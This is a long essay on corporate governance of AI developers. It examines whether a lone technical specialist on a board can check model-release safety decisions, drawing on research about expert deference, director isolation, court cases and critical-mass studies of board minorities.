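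Directors are supposed to cooperate, but a specialist who enjoys being the only one who understands the subject has something to lose by explaining it. These experiments also apply only up to a point, because in both studies of expert roles every member had a speciality, and any of them could understand a clue as soon as someone said it aloud. On the lone-specialist board only one person has the relevant knowledge, and a lay director who hears that the test allowed a single attempt may not know whether that matters. Announcing who the expert is gets the fact mentioned, but the other directors still need some technical literacy to judge it.

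The other directors also need a way to learn how far to trust the expert. In one of the studies in *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024), accurate feedback about performance made people better at identifying who had expertise. A board soon learns whether its marketing expert was right about a product, but it rarely gets that kind of feedback on judgments about catastrophic risk. If the company releases a model on the specialist's advice and nothing terrible happens, the specialist may have been right or just lucky, and the other directors will probably trust them a little more either way.

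### Better a fellow director than an executive?

A defender of the lone specialist could accept all of this and still argue that, without one, the lay directors would probably believe the executive who wrote the safety report, much as boards without security expertise relied on their security chiefs. A specialist director has no launch date to meet and no boss in the company, so if the board is going to defer to someone, it should be the specialist, who has less reason to distort the facts.

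Shapira and Nili reply that this assumes the bias stays the same when the expert is a director. They doubt it does, because directors are more likely to trust a colleague, and to trust one too much, than an executive or a hired consultant. Even a lay director remembers that management wants to launch when the head of safety says a test is adequate, but is less wary when a fellow director says so.

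The reply is plausible, though Shapira and Nili do not test it, and it may not be enough to answer the objection. Suppose eight alert lay directors would together catch a seriously flawed safety report one time in ten, mostly by insisting on an outside review, and a specialist would catch it six times in ten. The board would be much better off with the specialist, even if the other eight stopped looking altogether. These numbers are invented, but the specialist would have to be very bad, or the lay directors surprisingly good, for the answer to change. The defender of the lone specialist is probably right about technical flaws.

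Deference does more harm on questions that lay directors are able to ask, such as who ran the tests, whether anyone outside the company has seen them and why the launch can't wait a month. The Enron directors needed to ask questions like these about their chief financial officer's funds. A board that leaves a whole subject to one member tends to leave them the simple questions too.

The comparison also assumes that the other eight are lay directors. Technically literate colleagues would have less need to choose whom to believe, though Enron's audit committee shows that directors who are able to ask questions may not ask them. A board of lay directors has little other expertise to rely on if its specialist leaves or grows too close to the people who wrote the report.

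## How can a lone specialist be lost, compromised or isolated?

A single point of failure is a part whose loss disables the whole system. Engineers look for one by removing each part in turn and checking whether the system still works. If the nine-member board loses its former finance minister, it probably still has someone who can read accounts, but if it loses its only technical specialist, nobody left can judge a safety report. After years of deference, the other eight may be worse at judging one than if they had never had a specialist.

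The damage is greater when nobody notices the loss. After a resignation, the other directors know what they lack and can postpone a vote or hire a reviewer. But the other eight will keep relying on a specialist whose knowledge is out of date, or whom a consulting contract has made reluctant to object.

### Absence, resignation and recusal

The specialist may miss the meeting. A board can usually act with only a majority of its members present, whatever their expertise, so five lay directors could approve a release while the specialist is in hospital. They could wait a week, but that may conflict with management's planned launch date.

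A resignation leaves a longer gap, since finding a new director takes months even when there are plenty of candidates. Resigning is also the strongest threat a lone specialist has. A well-known scientist who left over safety would embarrass the company, and management might make concessions to prevent that. But if the specialist does resign, the remaining directors can't tell whether the complaint was justified.

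Recusal means staying out of a decision because of an outside interest that could bias one's judgment. It works well for most business. If a director owns part of an office building that the company may rent, that director can leave the room and the others can still assess the rent. When a lone specialist leaves, the board loses the specialist's knowledge along with the bias, and the lay directors have to take management's word. Having the specialist explain the evidence and leave before the vote would help little, because the other eight would vote based on that explanation, and a biased explanation would do nearly as much harm as a biased vote.

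A technical specialist on an AI developer's board is likely to need to recuse themselves often. Because only a few companies train the most advanced models, many people who have recently tested one have worked for one of those companies and may still own its shares. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, so a former employee of a rival may hold them for years. Researchers who leave often start or advise other companies, which may compete with the developer or buy its models. University researchers usually have fewer ties, but some depend on developers for access to models, computing power, grants or jobs for their students. A company that insisted on a specialist with no ties might have to choose among people who have never worked on the most advanced models or stopped some time ago.

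A board with several knowledgeable directors can lose one and still have expertise. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. Shapira and Nili report that Boeing agreed in the settlement to appoint a director with expertise in aircraft safety and to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. If one of three resigns or steps aside, two remain, provided that they don't all have the same outside interest. If all three used to work for the same rival, for example, they would all have to step aside at once.

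### Out of date or out of their field

A specialist who attends every meeting and has no conflicts of interest may still not know enough to judge a new model. Someone who left research a few years ago may have learned to test systems that answered one question at a time. If the new model works alone for hours and uses other software, that kind of test could miss much of what it can do. The specialist might approve the test because the method is familiar.

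A release decision also draws on several fields. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether the company's tests got the best performance out of the model, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the test tasks resemble the hard parts of making a biological weapon. The board may also need a security expert to judge whether thieves could copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who had them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Lay directors may think of all three questions as "AI" and put them to the same person.

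Some specialists go quiet, as one search consultant's clients noticed. For *Managing Difficult Directors*, Zangrillo, Keil and Pavićević (2026) interviewed more than 120 board chairs and directors in Australia, Europe, Britain and the United States. They suggest that directors with highly specialised knowledge, including of AI, may feel less comfortable contributing outside their own field unless invited. On a safety question, silence is better than a confident guess, as long as lay colleagues don't mistake it for approval.

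### How management can shut a specialist out

The problems described so far can arise without ill will. Managers who want approval can also deliberately weaken a specialist who is present, up to date and opposed to them.

Suppose the specialist has found the single attempts in the appendix and told the head of safety that the test is inadequate. Management can't easily remove a director, but it usually drafts the agenda and prepares the papers. It can schedule the release last, with fifteen minutes left after a morning on the budget. It can also send the full test report on Friday evening for a Monday meeting, which gives the specialist one weekend to check months of work.

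Management can also make board papers more technical than they need to be. Unlike the filtered reports that security chiefs described, these papers may leave nothing out. The specialist can read them, but if the specialist objects, the other directors can't follow the argument. They see two experts disagreeing about something obscure, one of whom runs the department that did the work.

The chief executive may also settle the matter before the meeting. Over a weekend, the chief executive could secure five votes by phoning directors and telling each one that the specialist is being overcautious. The specialist would then have to persuade those directors to go back on what they had said. Sounding out directors beforehand is normal, and the specialist can do it too, but explaining test design to a lay director over the phone is much harder than sounding confident. Some chairs guard against this.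 Peter Voser, who chairs the technology company ABB, has designed the board's process so that directors make decisions only in meetings, according to Zangrillo and colleagues.

Another method is to portray the specialist as narrow or uncommercial. Zangrillo and colleagues describe "misguided experts", who bog boards down in technical detail. One, a lawyer on the board of a European manufacturer, was always fully prepared but steered every topic towards legal risk. A chair has to manage such people. But if colleagues can't tell whether a line in an appendix matters, a specialist who keeps coming back to it will look much the same to them.

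The usual remedies would work on either person. Chairs can limit speaking time, put off-topic points on a list for later, give private feedback and, in the worst case, seek the director's removal. Zangrillo and colleagues also suggest asking experts what a technical point means for the company's long-term positioning. That question is usually sensible, but the number of attempts in a safety test may not affect positioning unless somebody misuses the model.

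They also criticise a human-resources expert who kept contacting the company's head of human resources between meetings to offer guidance on staffing. A safety specialist who phones the researchers to ask how they ran a test could attract the same complaint, although asking about the work is different from directing it. Asking is also one of the few ways to learn what a filtered report leaves out.

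Zangrillo and colleagues wanted to help chairs deal with disruptive directors, so their interviews show that these tools exist but not how often anyone misuses them. The risk of misuse is probably highest where the founder is also the chair, because someone who wants the launch then decides what counts as a distraction.

A company might even prefer a specialist it can ignore. Shapira and Nili warn of "board washing", in which a company's disclosures about its directors' expertise disguise how it behaves. Investors can read in annual filings that the board has an AI safety expert, but they can't see whether anyone listens to the expert.

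### A committee kept in the dark

A court case in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, shows how a powerful chief executive can isolate the people who are supposed to check a deal. Emerging Communications owned the only provider of local wired telephone service in the US Virgin Islands. Its chairman and chief executive, Jeffrey Prosser, controlled 52% of the shares and bought out the other shareholders in 1998. Because Prosser was on both sides of the deal, a special committee of three directors bargained for the other shareholders. It agreed to $10.25 a share. Jacobs (2004), the judge in *In re Emerging Communications, Inc. Shareholders Litigation*, put the fair value at $38.05.

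Richard Goodwin, a lawyer and author who had worked for Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, chaired the committee and did almost all its work. The other two members were in London and Indonesia, and the three never met in person. Prosser gave the company's latest financial projections to his own adviser and his lender but withheld them from the committee. He told Goodwin that $10.25 was already straining his financing, although he had enough financing to pay $11.40. The investment bank and law firm that had been advising the company switched sides to work for Prosser. Goodwin also sent messages to the other committee members through Prosser's secretary, which gave Prosser access to their strategy.

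Jacobs concluded that withholding the projections was enough to make the committee ineffective. The committee had hired a financial adviser, Houlihan, but its expertise didn't make up for the missing information. Houlihan worked from older projections and declared the price fair. A specialist on an AI developer's board would have the same problem if management ran two sets of tests and showed the board only the better set.

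### Cold shoulders from other directors

Fellow directors can also isolate a colleague. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) surveyed directors and chief executives of large American companies. They found that directors who had taken part in changes that gave a board more control over management, such as separating the jobs of chair and chief executive, experienced what they call social distancing on other boards. For example, colleagues left them out of informal meetings or asked for their opinion less often. Directors who had experienced this were less likely to take part in similar changes later.

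A survey can't fully establish why colleagues turned cold, since someone who pushes through unwelcome reforms may also be hard to work with. But the finding suggests that a director who challenges managers at one company can be shunned in meetings at another, even if the first company's managers do nothing.

American boards have changed since then. Chu and Davis (2016) found that large companies used to share many directors, with a well-connected "inner circle" at the centre, but that boards became less likely to favour these directors in the 2000s and the circle disappeared. Word about a troublesome director may therefore travel less easily between boards today.

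An AI specialist may have no other board seats to worry about, but AI research is a small field. If the same few companies offer the jobs, the research partnerships and access to the best models, a reputation for blocking a launch could harm a specialist more than it would a retired banker. The survey covered corporate directors in general, so applying its finding to AI specialists is a guess.

### Expertise without status

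An expert who has all the facts may still fail to persuade management. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, found numerous misstatements in the accounts of another client, Waste Management, but couldn't persuade the company to correct them. Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013) mention that case in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, which examines whether experts on audit committees restrain managers only when the committee also has high status.

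The researchers studied 29,074 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2001 to 2008. Of these, 2.8% had an accounting irregularity, meaning that the authorities alleged intentional misconduct or shareholders obtained a settlement over the accounts. The researchers measured expertise as the share of audit committee members with a background in accounting, finance or supervising financial reports. They measured status by seats on public boards, seats on private boards and degrees from elite universities. A committee had high relative status if, on all three measures, it compared better with its own chief executive and finance chief than the median committee did with theirs.

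Expertise alone had no significant link with irregularities, but Badolato and colleagues found that irregularities were 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points less common when experts sat on committees with high relative status. They found no such pattern for honest errors. That fits their explanation, since directors don't need much status to correct a mistake that managers are happy to fix. Expertise alone did help against milder manipulation, where managers use the discretion that accounting rules allow, and it helped more when combined with status. They kept the main conclusion in the version that the Journal of Accounting and Economics published in 2014.

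The results are discouraging for a company that hopes one eminent person will be enough. The status of the whole committee made a difference, but the chair's status alone had no detectable effect. The expertise that helped was supervisory, which people gain by running companies. Accountants, who are closer to technical specialists, tended to lower their committee's status.

The researchers got the 0.5-point estimate by adding two effects. High relative status was associated with a 2.1-point higher chance of an irregularity, and the combination of high status and expertise subtracted 2.6 points. Because they measured expertise as a share of the committee, adding the two effects in full seems to describe a committee made up entirely of experts. If so, a committee with one expert among five would get only a fraction of the 2.6-point reduction, perhaps too little to cancel the 2.1 points associated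 with status.

High-status directors may avoid companies with suspicious accounts, which would produce the same pattern even if they did not restrain managers. Badolato and colleagues tracked changes in committee membership and found little sign of this. An Indonesian study, *The Impact of Audit Committee's Financial Expertise and Status*, found no significant effect of committee status on the milder kind of manipulation, so the result may not hold everywhere.

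These measures leave out much of the power a founder can have over a respected academic on the board. The academic probably has elite degrees but few board seats, and a founder who dropped out of university and joined no other boards might score even lower. But that founder may control the votes, employ everyone who wrote the safety report and have a record of proving doubters wrong. The company's researchers may value the academic's reputation much more than directors from finance do. If the founder remarks that the professor has never launched a product, the professor needs support from colleagues whom the founder can't dismiss and who understand the professor's objection well enough to take it up themselves.

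### The director who knew the price was low

Emerging Communications had an outside director who could value the company without help. Salvatore Muoio ran an investment advisory firm and had spent years as a securities analyst, partly in telecommunications. He was not on the special committee. He told Goodwin that the committee might be able to get as much as $20 a share, and he later conceded that $10.25 was at the low end of any fair range. He nevertheless joined the board in approving $10.25, without objecting.

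Jacobs held Muoio personally liable, "albeit with reluctance". Muoio knew the price was unfair, or at least had strong reasons to believe it was, and Jacobs thought he should have urged the board to reject it and voted against it. The other directors could plausibly say they had relied on Houlihan, but Muoio had far less reason to defer because he knew the industry at least as well as Houlihan did.

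Four other directors who voted for the deal escaped damages. The company's charter protected directors who had only been careless, and Jacobs found no evidence that these four knew the price was unfair or had reason to think so. One of them, John Vondras, sat on the special committee and was an engineer with more than 25 years in telecommunications, the company's industry, but he evidently didn't know what the company was worth.

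Muoio was knowledgeable but compromised. One of Prosser's businesses paid him a $200,000 annual retainer, and he had recently sought up to $2 million for advising on an acquisition. Jacobs, the judge, thought Muoio's vote made sense only if he was protecting his chances of more work. Jacobs accepted that Muoio might sincerely have believed the price was just about fair, but Muoio had to prove it.

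Ordinary directors' fees can also create dependence. Vondras's fees were about 10% of his income that year, and he expected to remain a director after the deal. Jacobs decided that this was enough to undermine Vondras's independence. For a professor on the board of a rich AI company, fees could easily be a much larger share of income.

Mondaq's *Delaware Court Holds Directors With Specialized Expertise to a Higher Standard* describes the ruling as a warning to directors with special expertise. Such a warning could make a specialist more diligent, because someone who expects a court to ask what they knew has good reason to read the appendix, put objections in writing and vote no. If Muoio had done that, the deal would still have passed five to one, and he would probably have owed nothing.

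But the same warning could encourage silence. Muoio's remark to Goodwin about $20 a share helped to show what he knew, so a nervous specialist might keep such doubts private, or avoid looking closely enough to have any. Others might refuse the seat, which would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

The legal risk to an honest specialist is probably modest. Jacobs held Muoio liable because he had doubts, had a financial motive to suppress them and could not show that his reasons were innocent, not because he had missed something. The directors had to prove that the deal was fair because a controlling shareholder was on both sides of it, which would not usually be true of a decision to release a model. American courts generally defer to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith. The case therefore poses little risk to a specialist with no side contracts who misjudges a safety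 test, and more to one who spots the flaw and keeps quiet to please the founder.

The case also gives the other directors a less welcome incentive to stay uninformed. Muoio's four colleagues avoided damages partly because they didn't know enough to doubt the price. After a disaster at an AI developer with one specialist on its board, eight lay directors could hope to make a similar argument, but any who had learned to read a safety report would find that harder.

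## What does research on board minorities show about one, two and three members?

A board with two or three specialists would keep some technical knowledge when one of them resigned or had to leave the room. Colleagues and managers might also find several specialists harder to ignore than one. Researchers who study minorities on boards often say that a minority needs three members to have influence, but that figure comes almost entirely from work on women directors. The evidence about women is mixed, and the figure may not apply to technical knowledge.

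### Kanter's theory of tokens

In the 1970s Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied a large American company whose sales force of 300 included 20 women. She argued in *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (Kanter, 1977) that the proportions of different kinds of people in a group affect how they treat one another. She called the members of a very small minority tokens, because others treat them as representatives of a category rather than as individuals.

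According to Psych Safety's summary of Kanter's book *Men and Women of the Corporation*, a group is skewed when the minority makes up about 15% of it or less, tilted at roughly 20 to 35%, and balanced above that.

*Tokens in the Tower* (Hewstone, Crisp and colleagues, 2006) sets out three pressures that tokens face in a skewed group, then tests them. The first is visibility. Everyone notices what a token does, so a lone saleswoman who loses a client may feel that she has let down women in general as well as herself. The second is exaggerated contrast. When a token is present, members of the majority become more aware of what they have in common, exaggerate it, and leave the token out of their informal networks. The third is confinement to a role. The majority interprets the token's personality to fit a stereotype, expects her to act accordingly, and may even mistake one token for another.

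Kanter attributed these pressures to "rarity and scarcity, rather than femaleness per se". As a minority grows, its members can form alliances and others begin to tell them apart, but Kanter doubted that two people would always be enough for this. The political scientist Drude Dahlerup later borrowed the phrase "critical mass" from physics to describe women in Scandinavian politics, and put the turning point at about 30%. Writers on boards then converted this share into three members, which is about a third of most boards.

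The theory has had a mixed record since. Hewstone and colleagues tested it on men and women in universities. When they compared skewed groups with tilted ones, only one result depended on the proportions. Both men and women saw the women as more alike than the men, especially where women were very few. A second study added balanced groups and groups with more women than men. The tendency to see women as all alike faded as their share rose, and people's sense of their own group's influence and status rose linearly with its share, with no threshold. These results support Kanter's idea that proportions matter but give no reason to single out three members.

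Critics also argue that Kanter confused small numbers with low status. Male nurses are often a tiny minority at work, but Hewstone and colleagues cite several studies in which token men escaped the usual penalties, and some in which they gained better chances of promotion. If the critics are right, a minority that colleagues already respect may need fewer members to be heard, and one that they look down on may need more than three.

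### What directors say about one, two and three

The best-known source for the rule of three is *Critical Mass on Corporate Boards* (Kramer, Konrad and Erkut, 2006). It draws on interviews and discussions with 50 women directors, 12 chief executives (nine of them men) and 7 corporate secretaries from the 1,000 largest American companies.

Lone women on boards often made substantial contributions, but some said colleagues didn't listen to them, left them out of social events and even some discussions of decisions, or treated whatever they said as the "woman's point of view".

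A second woman helped because when the board passed over a point one of them had raised, the other could return to it and ask for a proper discussion, even if she disagreed. The two could also plan how to bring up a difficult subject. But everyone remained conscious of gender, which kept the women from working together as well as they could have.

The researchers wrote that "the magic seems to occur" with three women. Women became a normal part of the board, and because they often disagreed with one another, nobody could treat one woman as speaking for the rest.

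These accounts are useful for explaining how the number of women might matter, but they are weaker evidence of a threshold, because boards with three women probably differed from the others in other ways too. In 2005, 76 of the 500 largest American companies had three or more women on their boards, while 189 had two and 182 had one. The very largest companies tended to have the most women, so a director who compared her experience on two boards was often also comparing a big, sophisticated company with a smaller one.

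Broome, Conley and Krawiec (2011), in *Does Critical Mass Matter?*, found more limited support in a similar set of interviews. They report 46 interviews in the abstract and 48 in the main text. Forty of the participants had served on the board of a public company, and of these, 24 were women and 10 were not white.

Many of the directors had been the first woman or the first member of an ethnic minority on a board, and most said they had been comfortable with it. They had usually been the first at several earlier stages of their careers. "I've enjoyed tokenism a great deal," one joked. All of them said they had been effective even when they were the only one on the board. Several said they prepared more thoroughly than their male colleagues, partly because they felt a poor performance would make it harder for the next woman.

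One black director took part fully from his first meeting and said that being the only one on the board did not bother him. But the other directors went out to dinner the night before meetings without inviting him, and he suspected that they discussed business there.

Some of the directors' stories don't fit the rule of three well. On one board, two women said the company's financial projections were unrealistic. All the men thought so too, but none of them had said it. Two people were enough there, and one might have been. Another board had three women, but their careers had stalled while the company grew, and at least one of them felt that colleagues no longer took her seriously. She blamed her gender, but the director who told the story thought the three women's standing had not kept up with the company's.

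Two women on a board could also be seen as a faction. One director said that she and the only other woman rarely sat together at dinner because they didn't want people to think they agreed on everything. A lone member doesn't have this problem, and three or more members can more easily disagree in public.

Broome and colleagues separate two claims that are often made together. The first is that tokens work under strain, which eases when more people like them join the board. Their interviews gave this some support. The second is that having enough women on a board leads it to make different, distinctly feminine decisions. They found little evidence of this outside relations with employees, and most of their scepticism is about this second claim. For a company that wants its board to consider a minority's objections, only the first claim needs to be true.

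The directors' confidence is also hard to interpret. Women who hated being the only woman in the room were less likely to join a board or stay on one. Those who did join had reason to be proud of managing alone, and perhaps to play down the difficulties. On the other hand, Broome and colleagues brought up critical mass themselves, so the directors who endorsed the idea may have been agreeing with a theory they had just heard.

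### Counting questions in the minutes

Schwartz-Ziv (2017), in *Gender and Board Activeness*, avoided this problem by counting what directors did. The Israeli government supplied confidential board minutes from 11 for-profit companies in which it held a large stake. On average, women made up about 37% of their directors, far more than in most countries at the time. The minutes cover one year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and show what each person said.

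For each of the 1,313 items discussed at 155 full board meetings, Schwartz-Ziv recorded whether the board asked for more information or an update, and whether it took an initiative, such as changing a proposal or suggesting a different course. The boards did at least one of these on 12.4% of items. On the rest, they mostly accepted what was presented.

In the raw figures, the boards acted in one of these ways on 9.6% of items when no more than one woman was present, 11.0% with two women, 17.0% with three and 13.1% with four or more. After adjusting for differences between companies and between subjects, Schwartz-Ziv found that having at least three women and at least three men in the room raised the chance of action by 9.8 percentage points, which is 79% of the average rate. Having at least two of each made no significant difference.

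Women accounted for much of the change. An individual woman took one of these actions on 0.8% of items on average, and the presence of three or more women raised that by 1.4 percentage points but did not make men significantly more active. This is some reason to doubt the directors who said that being alone had made no difference to them, although they served on other boards in another country.

Women might have been more likely to attend meetings they expected to be lively, so Schwartz-Ziv used the schedule of committee meetings to predict who would attend. The companies paid directors for each meeting they attended, so a director with a committee meeting on the same day had more reason to come. The companies set these dates months ahead, before anyone knew the agenda. In this analysis, boards were still more active with three women present.

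A board can ask more questions without asking better ones or learning anything, but there is some evidence that these boards did more than ask questions. Across all 34 Israeli companies of this type from 2000 to 2009, weak financial results were more likely to lead to a change of chief executive if the board had at least three women and three men.

This is the strongest evidence for the rule of three, because it records behaviour and compares the same boards at different meetings. But it comes from 11 companies in one country, and one person did all the coding. The law had also required these boards to include women since 1993, so their male directors had years to get used to it.

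### Three women on the board, and still barriers

Minutes are worse at recording who tried to speak and gave up. For *Seen and not heard*, Tilbury and Sealy (2024) watched three boards at work and interviewed people about them. Each board had at least three women, which should have been enough to remove the barriers, according to the usual theory.

The researchers saw signs that female non-executive directors had trouble contributing across the whole agenda, particularly in critical debates. They advise chairs to watch for patterns in who takes part, and especially for women who get interrupted.

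The women on these boards supported one another in discussion, much as the pairs in the 2006 interviews had. Kramer and colleagues had presented such support as an advantage of having more women. Tilbury and Sealy instead treat the need for it as a drawback, because directors who have to help each other get heard have less attention left for the business. Both could be right, since an ally is valuable to a director whom colleagues ignore, even though it would be better not to need one.

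Three boards are too few to show how common this is, but they are enough to contradict a strict version of the rule, because they show that having three women on a board doesn't guarantee they will be listened to. Tilbury and Sealy explain this by arguing that gender can be a difference in status as well as in information or values, which is close to the older criticism of Kanter. Adding more women does not necessarily raise the status of any of them.

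### Innovation, profits and share prices

Other researchers have looked for a threshold in company results. Torchia, Calabrò and Huse (2011), whom Schwartz-Ziv cites, studied Norwegian boards in 2005 and 2006 and found that companies with at least three women on the board were significantly more innovative. That fits the rule, but the result could also arise because innovative companies are quicker to appoint women.

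Joecks, Pull and Vetter (2013), in *Gender Diversity in the Boardroom and Firm Performance*, followed 151 listed German companies from 2000 to 2005 and found a U-shaped relationship between the share of women on the board and company performance. Companies with a few women on the board performed worse than those with none, and companies did better than those with all-male boards only once women made up about 30% of the board. The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that performance was affecting appointments.

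If the U-shape is real, the early results of appointing one woman would discourage companies from appointing more. But company performance depends on many things besides the board, and some studies link women directors to better financial results, some to worse results, and some find no link.

A company that hurries to find three directors of a particular kind may have to accept less suitable ones. From 2008, Norwegian law required at least 40% of directors to be women, well above every proposed threshold. Schwartz-Ziv cites research that found lower profits and company values in the short term, as companies appointed younger and less experienced women.

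Investors seem to care whether a board has at least three women. Redor (2018), in *Gender diversity on corporate boards*, looked at share prices when companies announced that a woman was leaving the board, and found a negative reaction only when the departure left fewer than three women. The reaction reflects what investors expected and doesn't show how the departures affected the boards. Some investors may have been reacting to the rule of three itself, which had been in the business press for more than a decade by 2018.

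The threshold may also depend on the country. Zaccone and a co-author found that a critical mass of women was associated with better company performance in countries where progress towards gender equality had been slow, but not where it had been substantial. This would make sense if the extra members make up for women's low status, because a third woman would then change less where colleagues already take women seriously.

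### One ally

None of the board studies could assign people to boards at random. Laboratory experiments can vary the number of minority members while keeping everything else the same, but in much simpler settings.

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked groups of seven to nine male students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone got it wrong less than 1% of the time. All but one member of each group were working with Asch and had agreed to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The 123 real participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

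Asch then varied the number of opponents. A single opponent had little effect, and participants made errors 3.6% of the time. Two raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%. Adding more hardly changed the rate, and 15 opponents had no more effect than three.

Giving the participant one ally who answered correctly had a much larger effect, cutting errors to a quarter of their previous level. When the other dissenter instead gave an answer further from the truth than the majority's, participants still made errors only 9% of the time.

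Suppose one director on a board of nine disagrees with the other eight. A second dissenter reduces the opposition from eight to seven, and on Asch's figures that reduction should make no difference. The second dissenter helps because the first is no longer alone. In Stasser and Titus's experiments with student groups, too, a member who stood alone against three others never won the vote.

On this evidence, the step from one member to two matters most. The case for a third rests on Asch's experiments in which participants lost an ally. When the ally joined the majority after six rounds of support, participants gave in about as often as those who had never had an ally. When the ally instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. A minority of two is therefore fragile, since if one member is won over, the other may soon follow. In a minority of three, a member who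 loses one ally still has another. Asch did not test this, but the risk of losing an ally is a good reason to want a third member even if two can usually hold out.

The experiment is limited as evidence about boards. The participants were strangers to the group with nothing at stake, and they could see the right answer for themselves. Asch also measured whether a person could resist a majority, but not whether that person could persuade it.

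### A committed quarter

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola and colleagues (2018) tested whether a minority can change a majority's behaviour. They put people into ten online groups, showed them a picture of a face and paid them for agreeing on a name for it with a series of partners. Once a group had settled on a name, a few people working with the researchers began to use a different one and never gave way. These minorities changed the group's name for the face when they reached about 25% of the group, and failed when they were smaller.

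This was a true threshold, and it was lower than the 30 or 35% in the board studies. But participants had no reason to prefer one name to another. They earned more by matching their partners, so they switched once enough partners had. Directors who think a product should go ahead have reasons, and a stubborn quarter of the board may annoy them without changing their minds. The researchers expected the tipping point to vary with the setting, so 25% is not a rule for boards.

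### Three people or a third of the board?

On a board of nine, a rule requiring three people and a rule requiring a third of the board have the same effect. Three people are more than a third of a smaller board and less than a third of a larger one. The table shows the share of a board that one, two and three people make up, and how many people it takes to reach the shares researchers have proposed.

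| Size of board | One person | Two people | Three people | To reach 25% | To reach 30% | To reach 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 29% | 43% | 2 people | 3 people | 3 people |
| 9 | 11% | 22% | 33% | 3 people | 3 people | 4 people |
| 12 | 8% | 17% | 25% | 3 people | 4 people | 5 people |

On a board of seven, three people form part of a balanced group in Kanter's sense and need one more vote for a majority. On a board of nine, they need two more. On a board of twelve, they are a quarter of the members and need four more votes, and it would take five people to reach the 35% threshold that Schwartz-Ziv takes from Kanter.

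A minority's share of board seats should matter if the problem is that its members stand out, because three people are more conspicuous among twelve than among seven. If the problem is that they have nobody to back them up, the number of members should matter instead, since an ally is as useful on a large board as on a small one. Both problems seem real, so a large board probably needs somewhat more than three minority members, though not necessarily in proportion to its size.

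The evidence can't settle whether the number or the proportion matters, because most of the boards studied were of similar size. In the Israeli minutes, an average of 8.1 directors attended each board meeting, and three out of eight is 37.5%. Schwartz-Ziv found that boards were more active by 6.9 percentage points when women made up 35 to 65% of those present, and by 9.8 points when three directors of each gender were present. Widening the range to 25 to 75% brought no further gain.

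Committees seem to work differently from full boards. A typical committee meeting had about four people, and Schwartz-Ziv found no significant jump when at least one or at least two members of each gender were present. Women were more active than men in committees, perhaps because it is easier to speak up in a small group. A lone member of a five-person committee is also 20% of the group, which is outside Kanter's skewed range, but the same person is only 11% of a nine-member board.

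Schwartz-Ziv counted the directors who attended each meeting rather than everyone on the board. Women in the Israeli sample missed about 20% of the meetings they were invited to, and men missed about the same share. If each woman has an 80% chance of attending, independently of the others, a board with three women will have all three present at only about 51% of meetings (0.8³). With four women, at least three will be present at about 82% of meetings, and with five, at about 94%.

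## Does the rule of three apply to technical knowledge?

The rule of three comes from studies of women directors, many of whom had trouble getting colleagues to listen. A lone technical specialist often has nearly the opposite problem. On the nine-member board, the former finance minister accepted the specialist's opinion of the safety report without checking it. If extra women help because they make each woman harder to ignore, extra specialists might not help for the same reason, and three might not be the right number.

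### What groups expect of their members

Status characteristics theory, from sociology, explains why a group may treat two lone members so differently. People who work together on a task have to guess who will be good at it, often before anyone has contributed. They base the guess partly on personal characteristics that carry social status. Some of these, such as gender, ethnicity and age, are diffuse: people take them as signs of general ability. Others, such as training and experience, are specific to the task. The guesses then affect how the group receives what each member says. When someone contradicts the others, the group will wonder whether the others are wrong if it expects a lot of that person, but will probably assume the person is confused if it expects little.

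Gender has often lowered these expectations for women. Kellogg Insight's *When What You Know Is Not Enough* (2007) cites research in which women received lower ratings than men for similar work and had to meet a higher standard to be considered competent. Most of that research used tasks traditionally associated with men, as directing a company has long been, and the pattern partly reverses for tasks associated with women. But recognised expertise raises expectations. Colleagues may therefore ignore a lone woman and trust a lone specialist too much, even though each is one director in nine.

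The specialist may be a woman. Kellogg Insight describes an experiment in which Melissa Thomas-Hunt and Katherine Phillips asked people to rank items by their importance for escaping an Australian bushfire, first alone and then in groups. They counted the people whose solo rankings came closest to that of survival experts as experts, and compared groups that had one male expert with groups that had one female expert. Men and women did equally well alone, but the groups rated women as less expert than men, and rated the expert women as less expert than women who knew less. Groups with a female expert also did worse than groups with a male one.

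People counted as experts here because they ranked well, not because they had careers that others could see. A specialist director has usually earned the seat with a career that colleagues have read about, which should offer some protection. But knowledge doesn't guarantee influence. If colleagues doubt a board's only specialist because she is a woman, the original argument for having three women applies to her too.

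### How groups decide who the expert is

Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, tested the theory on self-managed production teams at a large American technology company. Teams that had been together longer and made decisions more democratically relied more on experience and education, and less on diffuse characteristics, to judge who was an expert. Teams performed better when the members with relevant experience and education had more influence.

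These characteristics affected a member's influence only by changing how expert the others thought that member was. Washington University in St. Louis' own summary, *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues* (2004), mentions one other source of influence, a formal leadership role.

It is hard to say which kind of team a board resembles. Directors may serve together for many years, but they meet only a few days a year, and a founder or strong chair dominates some boards. A board like that might judge expertise much as a new, centralised team does, and trust an eminent professor from a neighbouring field over a 30-year-old who was running safety tests last year. The comparison is loose, though, because production workers see one another's work every day and directors rarely do.

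A company can give its specialist a formal role without finding a second one, yet many companies don't. In *Enhancing AI Governance*, a report from the index company MSCI, Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood identified 286 AI experts among 14,528 directors of 1,120 large and medium-sized companies. They checked whether each expert was independent, had a financial stake in the company's success, sat on few enough boards to have time, and held a meaningful role such as a committee seat. Only 156 met all four conditions, and the most common failure was not holding a meaningful role.

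### What perceived experts talk about

Even an expert whom everyone recognises may not volunteer what only they know. Thomas-Hunt, Ogden and Neale (2003), in *Who's Really Sharing?*, studied discussions in groups whose members had different functions. Being seen as an expert did not lead people to emphasise their unique knowledge more. Perceived experts were more likely than other members to emphasise knowledge the group already shared and facts somebody else had contributed.

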